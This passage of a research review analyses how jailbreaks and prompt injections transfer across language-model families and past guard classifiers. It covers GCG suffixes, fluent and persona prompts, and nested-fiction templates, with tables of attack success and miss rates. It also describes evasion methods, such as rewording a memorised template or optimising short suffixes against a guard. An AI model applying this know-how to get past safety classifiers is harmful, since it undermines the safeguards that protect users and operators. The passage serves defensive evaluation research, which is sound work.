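Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite intervention in *AnchorRep*. They trained five models to represent harmful prompts differently from a second, fixed model, then attacked them with GCG suffixes from 20 sources. On Mistral 7B, the attack success rate fell from about 36% to 1%.

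The experiment can't show that separating the two models' representations stopped the attacks, so it isn't strong evidence that similarity causes transfer. The training also pushed the model towards refusal, and when the researchers removed the part that separated the representations, the transferred suffixes still failed. Without that part, Mistral's refusal rate on safe prompts that looked harmful rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the full method. Separating the representations therefore helped to keep the defended model usable.

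### Does transfer fall between families?

In one recent test it fell sharply. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email. The attacker wants the agent to do something its user didn't ask for, such as sending a message, so the results may not carry over exactly to jailbreaks.

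They made the injections on Qwen3-4B, kept those that succeeded there at least some of the time, and tried them on seven other models. Some injections targeted a single task, and others had to work across many.

| Target | Success of single-task injections | Success of many-task injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
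| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The injections kept a success rate of 22% to 36% within the Qwen family and almost completely failed outside it, though Gemini was a partial exception. Hofer and colleagues conclude that GCG suffixes are largely specific to a model family.

These targets also differ in how hard they are to attack, though. Even when the researchers developed attacks directly against GPT-5, their best method succeeded less than 5% of the time. A suffix from a close relative of GPT-5 might therefore have failed too. To isolate the effect of family, the test would have needed a target from another family that was about as easy to attack as the larger Qwen models.

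Yang and colleagues tested suffixes from several models against one target, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had released and that was trained to ignore injected instructions. They made the suffixes with a stronger version of GCG intended for developers who test their own models. A suffix made on a Llama 3 8B with the same kind of defense succeeded against the target 63.9% of the time, not much below its 75.3% success rate on new prompts for the model it was made on. Suffixes made on Mistral and Qwen models succeeded 0% of the time.

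The target's strength can't explain that gap, because all the suffixes were tested on the same model. But the two Llama models had similar defences as well as related weights, and Yang and colleagues attribute the transfer to both. The attack's goal was also easy, since it only had to make the model begin its reply with one particular word. Ordinary GCG suffixes transferred at 0% even between the two Llama models, but this is weak evidence about lineage because they had also failed on the surrogate.

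Wertheizer and colleagues, however, published a much larger set of success rates for GCG suffixes transferred between 19 models, mostly of around seven billion parameters, with 100 harmful requests per pair. The success rate depended far more on the target model than on the source. Llama 3 8B and Phi-2 had success rates of at most 1% for suffixes from any source, including their own. For NeuralChat, a Mistral derivative, the rate was between 60% and 82% for every source.

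Seven of the models belong to the Mistral family and four to the Llama family, so their results can fill in the kind of crossed table that separates the effect of lineage from the general weakness of the target. These are averages of the published rates:

| Target | Suffixes from the target itself | From other models in its family | From the other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Mistral-family models | 60% | 43% | 39% |
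| Four Llama-family models | 19% | 9% | 10% |

On the Mistral targets, suffixes from related models did 4 points better than suffixes from Llama models. On the Llama targets, suffixes from related models did 1 point worse than suffixes from outside the family. On average, sharing a family added less than 2 points, while the difference between Mistral and Llama targets was about 30. Most of the loss occurred when a suffix was used on any model other than the one that produced it, and switching to another family added little further loss. Chang and colleagues found much the same with their small models, where a new pretraining run changed a model's weaknesses more than different data did.

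Very close relatives were an exception. Starling and OpenChat, both in the Mistral family, had almost identical internal representations. Suffixes from OpenChat succeeded on Starling 78% of the time, slightly more often than Starling's own suffixes (75%). Without that pair, the family advantage for Mistral targets would be even smaller.

These averages also rely on an automated grader with a known error rate to decide what counted as a success. They count requests that a poorly trained model would have answered without a suffix, which makes transfer to weak targets look higher than it is. This inflation should affect suffixes from both families about equally, but it could hide a difference between families on a target that complies with almost anything.

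Wertheizer and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about similarity from their results. The correlation between similarity and transfer was +0.91 within families but −0.34 between them, so more similar models from different families shared slightly fewer suffixes. All four similarity measures they tried showed this reversal.

The high figure within families deserves some caution because it comes from 26 pairs in three families. Fifteen of those pairs were Mistral models, which were extremely similar and mostly easy to jailbreak, while pairs of Llama models were less similar and harder to jailbreak. Pooling the families could therefore produce a high correlation even if similarity made little difference within each one. The researchers also excluded Hermes-2, a Mistral-family model. Suffixes from the other Mistral models worked much less well on Hermes-2 than its suffixes worked on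 them, and including it lowers the correlation to +0.78. Finally, the researchers placed Baichuan2 in the Llama family because its representations are similar, although it doesn't descend from Llama.

This result conflicts less with Angell and colleagues' than it appears to, because a success rate rises with the target's general weakness, while AUROC depends only on how jailbreaks rank against each other. Jailbreaks can therefore rank in nearly the same order on two models even if most of them succeed on one and almost none on the other.

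Given all these results, a shared family probably matters most when the target is hard to attack and the two models are very closely related. Many kinds of suffix work on an easily jailbroken model, so the source hardly matters. A well-defended model may be vulnerable only to a suffix that fits it closely, and such a suffix is more likely to come from a near relative. The audit by Yang and colleagues fits this account, but the Llama 2 results fit it less well. Suffixes from Llama 2 itself succeeded against it 23% of the time, while those from every other source succeeded at most 1% of the time, even those from Vicuna and Orca-2, which are both Llama derivatives.

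A suffix can even work better on an unrelated model than on its source. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao, 2025) made GCG suffixes on Llama 2 that succeeded 9% of the time on that model but 17% of the time on GPT-4. The study is small, the models are old, and its two results tables give very different figures for GPT-3.5, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. Still, they suggest that a low success rate on the source model doesn't guarantee a lower one elsewhere.

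### Readable prompts may transfer differently

Nearly all the figures on transfer between model families come from adversarial suffixes. We have less reason to expect readable prompts to depend on one model's peculiarities. A persona prompt, for example, works through its meaning, which any capable model will understand in roughly the same way.

The direct evidence for this is thin. Downey-Webb and colleagues also used a method in which one language model rewrites a request until another complies. Prompts developed this way against Llama 2 succeeded on it 3% of the time, and on Phi-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 7.5% to 9.5% of the time. The rates varied less between the new targets than those for suffixes did, but all were low. The study's automated grader agreed with human judgements only 60% of the time on these prompts, compared with 92.5% for suffixes.

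A model can understand a prompt without obeying it. Hofer and colleagues found that readable injections claiming authority over the agent often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but largely failed on GPT-5. The few injections that succeeded on GPT-5 instead fit into the task the user had already set. So a strong model can resist a style of readable attack that works well on weaker models.

### Why rougher suffixes may generalise better

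If GCG optimises a suffix for one model and one request, more optimisation could make the suffix more specialised to them. This is like overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B. They tried 15 suffixes from five source models, each on 29 requests it had not been optimised for. On average, the suffixes succeeded 51% of the time. Those that had scored worst on the GCG objective succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The most successful suffix worked on 93% of the new requests, and its original search had ended with a poor score. The researchers suggest that a heavily optimised suffix fits the wording of its original request, while a less optimised one relies on a broader change in the model's activations.

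The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Judging by the overall average, only three of the 15 suffixes were in the poorly scoring group, so one unusual suffix could account for much of the gap. A second test by the same researchers found a slight difference in the other direction, with suffixes from a very short search succeeding on new requests 30% of the time and those from a full search 36% of the time. A safer conclusion is that a suffix gains most of its general effect early in the search and little from further optimisation.

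Both tests measured transfer to new requests on a single target, and a suffix that generalises across requests won't necessarily generalise across models. Hofer and colleagues' figures suggest that the two kinds of generalisation may be linked. On Qwen3-32B, injections made for a single task succeeded about 40% as often as on the source model, while those made to work across many tasks succeeded about 76% as often. The many-task injections also had a higher success rate on Gemini (7.7% against 1.9%), although theirs had been lower on the source model. But both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

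## Does a prompt optimised against the generator also get past the guard?

A prompt that jailbreaks the generator gets past the guard only if it also makes the guard score the label "safe" above "unsafe", which the attacker's search did not optimise for.

### Why the guard might catch what the generator doesn't

GCG optimises a suffix to make the generator begin its reply affirmatively. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) lists many later suffix methods that build on it.

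A guard chooses between two words. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) sets out the usual calculation. Let z be the score that the guard gives each label after reading the text:

probability of "unsafe" = e^z(unsafe) / [e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe)]

If a guard gives "unsafe" a score of 3 and "safe" a score of 1, its probability of "unsafe" is about 0.88. At a threshold of 0.5, a suffix gets past this guard only if it raises "safe" by more than 2 points relative to "unsafe". A search on the generator doesn't calculate either score, so a suffix that shifts them this far does so by chance.

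The harmful request also usually stays readable. *RigorLLM* (2024), which introduced a moderation system of the same name, relies on this. It argues that a suffix may make the generator agree to a request but doesn't change what the request means. If it did, the generator couldn't give the attacker a useful answer.

An operator can also keep the suffix from a response-side guard by showing the guard only the generator's answer, although Llama Guard normally takes the prompt as input too. When the calibration researchers tested guards on jailbreak material, the guards' confidence generally matched their accuracy better on answers than on prompts. The researchers suspect that attacks make prompts more unusual than the resulting answers.

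These arguments are much weaker for fluent attacks, which can reword the request itself so that both models treat it as harmless. Even a meaningless suffix may cause the guard to misclassify a prompt, because the guard is also a language model and odd strings can affect its output even when they weren't optimised against it.

### Prompts made on Vicuna, tested on Llama Guard 3

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the most direct test of whether prompts optimised against a generator also get past a guard. They tested two generators, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They ran their main attack three times, with different random choices each time.

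The guard was Llama Guard 3 8B, one of seven safeguards in the study. One filter blocked text to which a language model assigns very low probability, and another checked for unusual tokens. Two probes, which are simple classifiers, read the generator's activations at an early and a middle layer. The last two changed how the generator worked. One added an instruction that encouraged refusal, and the other had the generator answer several scrambled copies of a prompt and followed the majority.

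The main attack searched for fluent prompts that surround a request with framing text. Like GCG, it aimed to make the model's reply open affirmatively, but the fluency of its prompts made them closer to persona prompts than to suffixes. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested one ready-made suffix by adding it to every request.

The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna for four set-ups. An attack counts as successful only if the safeguard lets it through and the generator's answer is harmful.

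| Prompts | No safeguard | Likelihood filter | Middle-layer probe | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 7% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Requests with the suffix | 32% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| Fluent prompts made against unprotected Vicuna | 76% | 76% | 75% | 1% |

With no safeguard, the fluent prompts succeeded on 76 of the 100 requests. The guard reduced that to one. The suffix seems to have made no difference to the guard, which blocked 98% of the requests with or without it. The likelihood filter stopped every suffix but none of the fluent prompts, so it would have scored perfectly in a test that used only suffixes.

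The researchers ran eight searches, one against unprotected Vicuna and one against each safeguard. They then tried the 800 resulting prompts on every safeguard, and the guard blocked 786. Only one search had used the guard's verdicts. The other seven produced 700 prompts. Of these, 510 breached unprotected Vicuna, and 8 of those 510 also got past the guard. The guard therefore missed about 1.6% of the prompts that breached unprotected Vicuna and had not been tuned against the guard.

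Of the full set of 800 prompts, the guard let 14 through, and 11 of those breached Vicuna. Since 73.5% of all the prompts breached Vicuna, about 10 would be expected if the guard's misses were unrelated to Vicuna's failures. The two models' failures were therefore almost uncorrelated in this set (phi of about 0.02), although 14 misses are too few for a reliable estimate.

Alotaibi and Ahmed say the guard succeeded because it recognised the framing text as a jailbreak attempt. But Llama Guard 3 has no category for jailbreaks, and it blocked plain requests about as often as fluent prompts. A simpler explanation is that the search left the harmful request visible and the guard reacted to that.

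The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but barely reduced the success of the fluent prompts. It is about as closely related to the generator as a safeguard can be, because it reads the generator's own activations. A prompt that changes those activations also changes the probe's input, whereas a separate guard processes the text independently. The probe was not simply set to be more lenient than Llama Guard, since 26% of one set of safe prompts went unanswered with either safeguard. But the probe is also a far simpler classifier, so its relation to the generator may explain only part of the gap between them.

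A probe can block many prompts and still add little protection. On Llama 2, the same kind of probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, but the pattern of successful attacks hardly changed because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

### The guard's costs and a stronger attack

The figures for shared prompts come from one of the three repeats. The other two would probably give similar figures, because even the searches that could query the guard succeeded in only 3% of attempts across all three repeats.

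Grading errors are also unlikely to overturn the result. When the automated grader declined to judge an answer, a second grader from another developer graded it. One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts. These labels raised the attack success rate by at most 6 percentage points for any safeguard, which is small compared with the gap between 76% and 1%. The guard's decision to block a prompt also doesn't depend on a grader.

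The guard blocked many legitimate requests. With it in place, 26% of JailbreakBench's safe prompts went unanswered, as did 35% of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. Vicuna alone refused 8% and 16%, so the guard added 18 and 19 percentage points. Both sets are harder than ordinary traffic, so most users would see fewer false alarms. But loosening the guard to reduce false alarms might also let more attacks through.

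A second kind of attack did much better against the guard. A language model read the generator's reply and rewrote its own prompt in response. With the guard in place, 58 of 300 attempts (19%) succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of attempts failed, but most attempts also failed without the guard, when 67 of 300 succeeded. The guarded runs had an advantage because they began with prompts from the unguarded runs, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the guard seems to have been little help against an attacker who could adapt to it.

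The search used the guard's verdicts to choose its prompts, so the 19% is not a transfer rate. It doesn't measure how many rewritten prompts would have got past a guard the attacker had never consulted. Alotaibi and Ahmed report shared-prompt results only for the first kind of attack, which apparently left the request easy to recognise. The 1% therefore applies to one style of fluent prompt, and rewriting that hides the request could well transfer better.

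### A separate guard from the same family

The guard and both generators all descend from Meta's models, so the experiment does not test transfer between unrelated lineages. Llama Guard 3 8B is built on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B Chat is an earlier Meta model, and Vicuna 7B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B.

The guard and the generators are not closely related, though. Llama 3.1 came from a new pretraining run and uses a different tokenizer. A new run greatly changed the weaknesses of Chang and colleagues' small models, so the guard's weaknesses may have been quite different from the generators'. The Llama 2 answers in the guard's safety data are another link between the two.

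This is good evidence that a separate guard can stop prompts made for the generator even when both come from the same company's model family. The study didn't include a guard from another family, so it can't be used to estimate what one would add. Any gain on these prompts would also have been small. The guard missed only 8 of the 510 that had breached Vicuna, so a perfect guard would have improved on it by 1.6 percentage points.

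Comparing the Vicuna and Llama 2 experiments doesn't show the effect of lineage either, because both generators are built on Llama 2 and differ more in safety training than in family. The guard blocked 96% of the fluent prompts in each experiment. Llama 2 was much harder to attack than Vicuna, and attacks on it succeeded 15% of the time without the guard and about 1% with it.

### What the other six safeguards added

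Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked all seven safeguards together, letting the search adapt to the whole stack. On Vicuna, the stack let through 7 of 300 attacks and the guard alone let through 9, a difference that could easily be chance.

The extra safeguards caused many more refusals of legitimate requests. The full stack refused 83 of JailbreakBench's 100 safe prompts, while the guard alone refused 26. The full stack also refused 398 of the 400 safe prompts from OR-Bench. Of the 83 refused JailbreakBench prompts, 23 passed every safeguard when each was tested separately. The full stack refused them because two of the safeguards alter how the generator responds, and other safeguards then judge the altered response.

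Without the guard, the remaining six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks on Vicuna. The best of the six let through 65% alone, so adding the other five blocked only about 7 percentage points more. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member. On Llama 2, the six together let through 6.3%, while the best single safeguard let through 5.3%. When the guard was added, none of the 300 attempts got through.

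*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the work, reported that a direct attack on the stack of six safeguards on Vicuna found no working prompt, although separate tests had predicted that 19% of attacks would succeed. In the later version, the stack did worse than predicted. The original search may have stopped too early, which would have made the stack look stronger than it was. An attack's failure to find a working prompt is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

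None of the pairs contained two guards, so these results don't rule out a benefit from adding a second guard of another lineage. They suggest that a builder should test both guards together, including on safe requests, before assuming that the second one helps.

### Very few tests cover several guard families

As of December 2026, no published test seems to have scored suffixes made on several generator families against fine-tuned guards from several families. Three papers from 2024 come closest.

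The RigorLLM paper took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, another public test set, and added three suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco, both derived from Llama. It also used fluent prompts made on Llama 2 7B. It tested all of these on the original Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit whose prompt check asks a general language model whether a request is acceptable. The table converts the paper's detection rates into miss rates.

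| Classifier | Plain requests | With the three suffixes | Fluent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 16% | 21% to 30% | 35% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 6% | 36% to 53% | 34% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 94% | 95% to 99% | 97% |

Suffixes made for a generator got some requests past Llama Guard, but with each of the three, more than half of the misses would probably have happened without the suffix. The fluent prompts raised the miss rate more. They came from Llama 2 7B, the model on which Meta built Llama Guard, so the larger effect could reflect shared weights, the fluent style or both. The general model in NeMo Guardrails had the lowest miss rate before the suffixes were added and the largest increase afterwards. That fits the idea that fine-tuning a model to classify makes it less sensitive to attacks on chatbots, although Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails also differ in other ways.

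Llama Guard's activations apparently still distinguished the harmful requests even when its output was "safe". The researchers built a detector that compares each prompt with labelled examples, using Llama Guard's activations to decide which examples are closest. Without using Llama Guard's verdict, this detector caught at least 99% of the attacks. But the researchers didn't add the suffixes to safe requests, so the detector may have caught some attacks because of the suffix rather than the harmful request.

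Suffixes can also make a classifier more likely to flag a request. Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity, flagged 38% of the requests without a suffix when its threshold was set deliberately low. It flagged 72% with one suffix and 8% with another.

The second paper, *AEGIS* (2024), reports that typical GCG suffixes failed to transfer to guards based on NVIDIA's NeMo models. This is the closest thing to a result for an unrelated guard, since NVIDIA developed those models separately from Llama. But the researchers couldn't make a suffix specifically for the NeMo guards, so we can't tell whether the suffixes failed because they were made for another model family or because these guards resist suffixes in general.

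The third is the calibration study, which mixed GCG suffixes with other jailbreaks, so its results can't isolate the suffixes' effect. They do allow a rough check of whether lineage matters for guards that classify responses. The study included two classifiers from HarmBench, a project that tests jailbreaks, one built on Llama 2 and the other on Mistral. On answers from four Llama-family generators, the Llama classifier had an average F1 score of 84 and the Mistral classifier 87. On answers from three Mistral-family generators, both averaged 92.

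When these averages are combined, the unrelated pairs score less than 2 points higher. Most of that difference comes from Llama 2's answers, where both classifiers had their lowest scores, and the samples for individual generators were small. F1 also counts false alarms, so it is not a conditional miss rate. Any effect of lineage in these data is too small to separate from noise.

### Why another test found an 82% miss rate

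*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) reported that prompts found by a search using Llama 3.1 8B evaded four Meta and OpenAI classifiers about 82% of the time on average. One of OpenAI's services missed the most. The gap between 82% and 1% is so large that the two tests must differ in some important way.

The choice of classifiers probably explains part of the gap. Two of the four are OpenAI moderation services, and the requests came from AdvBench. In the RigorLLM test, OpenAI's service as it stood in early 2024 missed 94% of unmodified AdvBench requests. If a classifier would have missed the original request, its failure to flag the modified version isn't evidence that the attack worked.

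But OpenAI's services can't account for the whole difference. Even if both missed every prompt, Meta's two guards, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, must have missed at least 64% on average for the four classifiers to average 82%. If Llama Guard 4 also missed everything, Llama Guard 3 must still have missed at least 28%. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the same generation of guard and found a miss rate below 2% on their shared prompts.

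The wording of the prompts most likely explains the rest. Alotaibi and Ahmed's own results for Llama Guard 3 rose from 3% to 19% when they changed the kind of search. A search that rewords the request more thoroughly can hide what the guard is meant to detect, even if the attacker was targeting only the generator.

The generator may have affected the wording too. Vicuna is easy to jailbreak, so a search can succeed on it without disguising the request. A search on a more resistant model such as Llama 3.1 may have to disguise it. But this can't be the full explanation, because Llama Guard 3 also blocked nearly all the fluent prompts in the experiment on Llama 2, which is hard to jailbreak.

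The 82% is the share of prompts that the classifiers failed to flag, whereas the 1% includes only prompts that got past the guard and produced a harmful answer. This difference hardly matters in Alotaibi and Ahmed's data, since 11 of the 14 prompts that the guard missed also drew a harmful answer from Vicuna.

Shared lineage could also have raised Llama Guard 3's miss rate, because the 8B version descends from Llama 3.1 8B, the model the attackers used for their search. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard and generators were more distantly related to each other. But the classifier that missed the most came from OpenAI and has no known connection to Llama. A high miss rate therefore doesn't require shared lineage, although that classifier may have missed most of the requests in plain form too.

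## How do guards from different lineages fare against the same persona prompts and suffixes?

The widest published comparison comes from Bassani and Sanchez at the European Commission, who sent the same attack prompts to 13 guards and one chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct. They asked the chat model to moderate in two ways, once with MD-Judge's instruction, so the comparison has 15 entries. Six are based on Meta's Llama, four on IBM's Granite, three on Mistral 7B and two on Google's Gemma 2.

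The study used 100 blatantly dangerous requests from a public test set and 100 safe ones. It did not include a generator, so it gives each guard's miss rate but not its conditional miss rate.

The study's persona prompts test whether attacks transfer to guards, since chatbot users and researchers wrote them to jailbreak chat models. Bassani and Sanchez ran the suffix search separately against each guard, so the suffixes are direct attacks.

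### Persona prompts written for chatbots

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) gives some reason to expect guards to resist persona prompts. It compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones in three families of chat models. When a role-play wrapper turned a refusal into compliance, the model's activations still separated harmful from harmless at the request itself. The separation faded at the point where the answer begins, and restoring it there brought refusals back. Role-play therefore seems to weaken the link between recognising harm and refusing. A guard only has to report the harm, so this weakness may affect it less.

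But recognition of harm can also fail. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, measured the harm signal at the end of the request in 15 chat models. Rewording the requests made the signal less reliable, especially when the new wording used persuasive framing.

Bassani and Sanchez put each of their requests into 84 jailbreak templates that users had shared online. Most of the templates rely on role-play or on orders to ignore earlier instructions. All figures in the table are percentages.

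| Model | Base | Unsafe requests missed without a template | Missed in a template, on average | Missed in at least one template | Safe requests flagged in a template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | Granite 3.0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | Granite 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 53 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | Granite 3.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 85 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | Granite 3.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 45 |
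| Llama Guard | Llama 2 | 14 | 32 | 100 | 4 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 52 |
| Llama Guard Permissive | Llama 2 | 6 | 5 | 100 | 18 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 | 8 | 26 | 100 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama 3.2 | 3 | 5 | 100 | 15 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 8 |
| MD-Judge | Mistral 7B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B | 13 | 55 | 100 | 38 |
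| Mistral with MD-Judge's instruction | Mistral 7B | 2 | 3 | 100 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Gemma 2 | 26 | 30 | 100 | 2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Gemma 2 | 28 | 29 | 100 | 7 |

For nine of the 15 entries, every unsafe request got through in at least one template. Granite Guardian, MD-Judge and NVIDIA's Llama Guard Defensive missed at most 8%.

The 100% figures assume an attacker who can try all 84 templates on a request and use whichever works, so they can be much higher than a guard's average miss rate. A guard that missed every request in one template and caught every request in the other 83 would score 100%, with an average miss rate of about 1%. Llama Guard 3 1B missed 5% of the prompts on average. To beat a whole system, the attacker also needs the same template to work on the generator.

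Chang and colleagues provide some evidence on how well jailbreak templates transfer, though only between generators. The most effective of their 91 templates on one model was also the most effective on a model from another pretraining run in only 27% of pairs. Strong prompts as a group transferred much better. The top tenth of prompts against one model succeeded only about 7% less often against a model from another run. An attacker with several strong templates therefore loses much less effectiveness on a new model than one who relies on a single favourite.

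### Safe requests in the same templates

The guards that resisted the templates also flagged many safe requests inside them. MD-Judge caught every unsafe request but also flagged 89% of the safe ones, so it was mostly reacting to the template. Bassani and Sanchez could not tell whether such guards had overfitted to jailbreaks in their training data or whether some templates are harmful in themselves, in which case flagging them could be correct.

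The share of unsafe requests that a guard flags, minus the share of safe requests that it flags, gives a single score that reflects both kinds of error. A guard that reacts only to the template scores zero, and a perfect one scores 100. On the table's averages, MD-Judge scores 11 and Granite Guardian 3.1 2B scores 15. Llama Guard 3 8B scores highest, at 82, even though every request got past it in at least one template.

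These scores show no clear ranking by lineage. They range from 48 to 82 for the Llama guards and from 15 to 78 for the Granite guards, while the two Gemma guards score 64 and 68. The scores depend on each guard's default threshold and weight misses and false alarms equally.

Guards with similar false-alarm rates are fairer to compare. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma 2B each flagged 2% to 4% of the safe requests in templates and missed 26% to 32% of the unsafe ones, so switching between these Llama and Gemma guards would have made little difference to how many attacks got through. Llama Guard Defensive and Granite Guardian 3.0 8B were stricter. They flagged about half of the safe requests, and their worst-case miss rates were 6% and 2%.

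Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, the smallest Granite guard, seems to have had an advantage on these templates that caution alone doesn't explain. It flagged 22% of the safe requests and had a worst-case miss rate of 8%. Llama Guard Permissive flagged nearly as many, 18%, but its worst-case miss rate was 100%. Plain Mistral flagged 38%, and its worst-case miss rate was no lower.

A miss rate can be misleading on its own. In another part of the study, Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.0 8B caught every unsafe request written in a certain character encoding, but they also flagged every safe request in that encoding. Granite Guardian also flagged between 7% and 62% of safe requests with typos, depending on the version and the kind of typo. No other model flagged more than 3% of these.

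### Nested fiction, before and after rewording

Bassani and Sanchez also tested a published attack that places one fictional scene inside another, using five versions with different settings. The table gives the percentage of unsafe requests that each guard missed in at least one version, first with the original template and then with one the researchers reworded while keeping its logic.

| Guard | Original template | Reworded template |
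|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0 | 98 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0 | 29 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0 | 51 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 2 | 52 |
| Llama Guard | 80 | 100 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 9 | 97 |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 43 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 90 | 81 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 62 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15 | 68 |
| MD-Judge | 70 | 85 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 27 | 87 |
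| ShieldGemma 9B | 33 | 80 |

Granite Guardian looked almost immune to the original template, but worst-case misses rose to between 29% and 98% when the wording changed. Any immunity that came from its Granite base should have survived the rewording, because the weights, the harmful requests and the logic of the scene all stayed the same. The simplest explanation is that these guards had seen the original template, or something close to it, during training.

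The results on safe requests support this explanation. Three of the four Granite guards flagged at least 92% of the safe requests in every version of the original template. The fourth, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, usually did the same, but in one version it flagged 98% of the unsafe requests and only 1% of the safe ones, so it must have responded partly to the request itself.

The rise in misses would be weaker evidence without those safe requests, because the new wording was also harder for guards that showed no sign of recognising the old one. Plain Mistral's miss rate, for example, rose from 70% to 100%. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that ShieldGemma had also seen the original template, but a guard that had merely memorised it would be expected to flag safe requests in it, and ShieldGemma flagged none. The researchers did not put safe requests into the reworded template, so it is hard to tell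 how much of Granite Guardian's remaining advantage came from caution.

One version of the reworded template also transferred between lineages. Llama Guard missed all 100 unsafe requests, Granite Guardian 3.0 2B missed 97, ShieldGemma 2B missed 86 and MD-Judge missed 84. The last three guards caught 3, 14 and 16 requests, so together they caught at most 33. At least 67 of the 100 prompts therefore got past all four guards, each of which has a different base model.

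High miss rates alone can produce this much overlap. With one version of the original template, Llama Guard 2 missed 90 of 100 requests and MD-Judge missed 70, so they shared between 60 and 70 misses. If their misses were independent, they would share about 63. The two guards' errors may therefore have been nearly uncorrelated even though they missed most of the same attacks, and a different lineage can't help much when both guards usually fail.

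Bassani and Sanchez don't report whether the reworded prompts still jailbreak a generator. If they no longer work, the 67 prompts would get past the guards without producing a harmful answer.

### Guards with the same base

Bassani and Sanchez did not design their study to isolate lineage, but its tables allow some comparisons between lineages. The interpretation of those tables below is this report's, not theirs.

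A guard's base weights don't determine how it handles the 84 templates. MD-Judge and Mistral 7B Instruct share a base model, but with the most effective template, MD-Judge missed no requests and Mistral missed all of them. Three guards descend from Llama 2 7B. Their worst-case miss rates were 100% for Meta's original Llama Guard and NVIDIA's Permissive version, but 6% for NVIDIA's Defensive version.

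Much of the difference between the two NVIDIA guards may be that the Defensive version is stricter. It flagged 52% of the safe requests in templates, while the Permissive version flagged 18%. A builder could probably produce a similar difference with one guard by adjusting its threshold.

The two Mistral entries differ only in their instruction. Giving the chat model MD-Judge's instruction reduced its average miss rate on the templates from 55% to 3%, while false alarms stayed almost the same (38% and 39%). Few builders could gain as much by switching guard families. On the original nested fiction, however, the instruction raised worst-case misses from 70% to 83%.

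The results fit whether a guard was trained on attacks better than they fit which base model it uses. According to Bassani and Sanchez, only the makers of Granite Guardian and MD-Judge report training their guards on adversarial prompts, and these guards make up five of the six that resisted the 84 templates. Since every Granite-based model in the study had this training, the effect of the Granite base can't be separated from the effect of the training. The Mistral comparison does separate base from training, at least roughly. In that comparison, the specially trained guard did far better on unsafe requests, but mostly because it flagged any request placed in a template.

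### Suffixes made for each guard

Without a suffix, the 15 guards missed harmful content about 7% of the time. In direct attacks, a one-token suffix fooled them 44.5% of the time on average, and a four-token suffix fooled each of them 81% to 100% of the time.

| Base family | Models | Average miss rate, one token | Range, one token | Range, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 4 | 24% | 8% to 41% | 93% to 100% |
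| Llama | 6 | 46% | 15% to 97% | 81% to 100% |
| Gemma | 2 | 57% | 53% to 61% | 93% to 97% |
| Mistral | 3 | 61% | 15% to 89% | 86% to 100% |

With one-token suffixes, the Granite guards did best on average. Their makers had trained them on suffixes from GCG, the search method also used in this test, which may have helped. But Llama Guard Defensive and Mistral with MD-Judge's instruction each missed only 15% without any reported training of this kind. By four tokens, Granite Guardian had lost its advantage.

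These results show that guards of every tested lineage are weak against an attacker who can optimise against them. The researchers tried each suffix only on the guard they had made it for, so the results don't show whether suffixes transfer.

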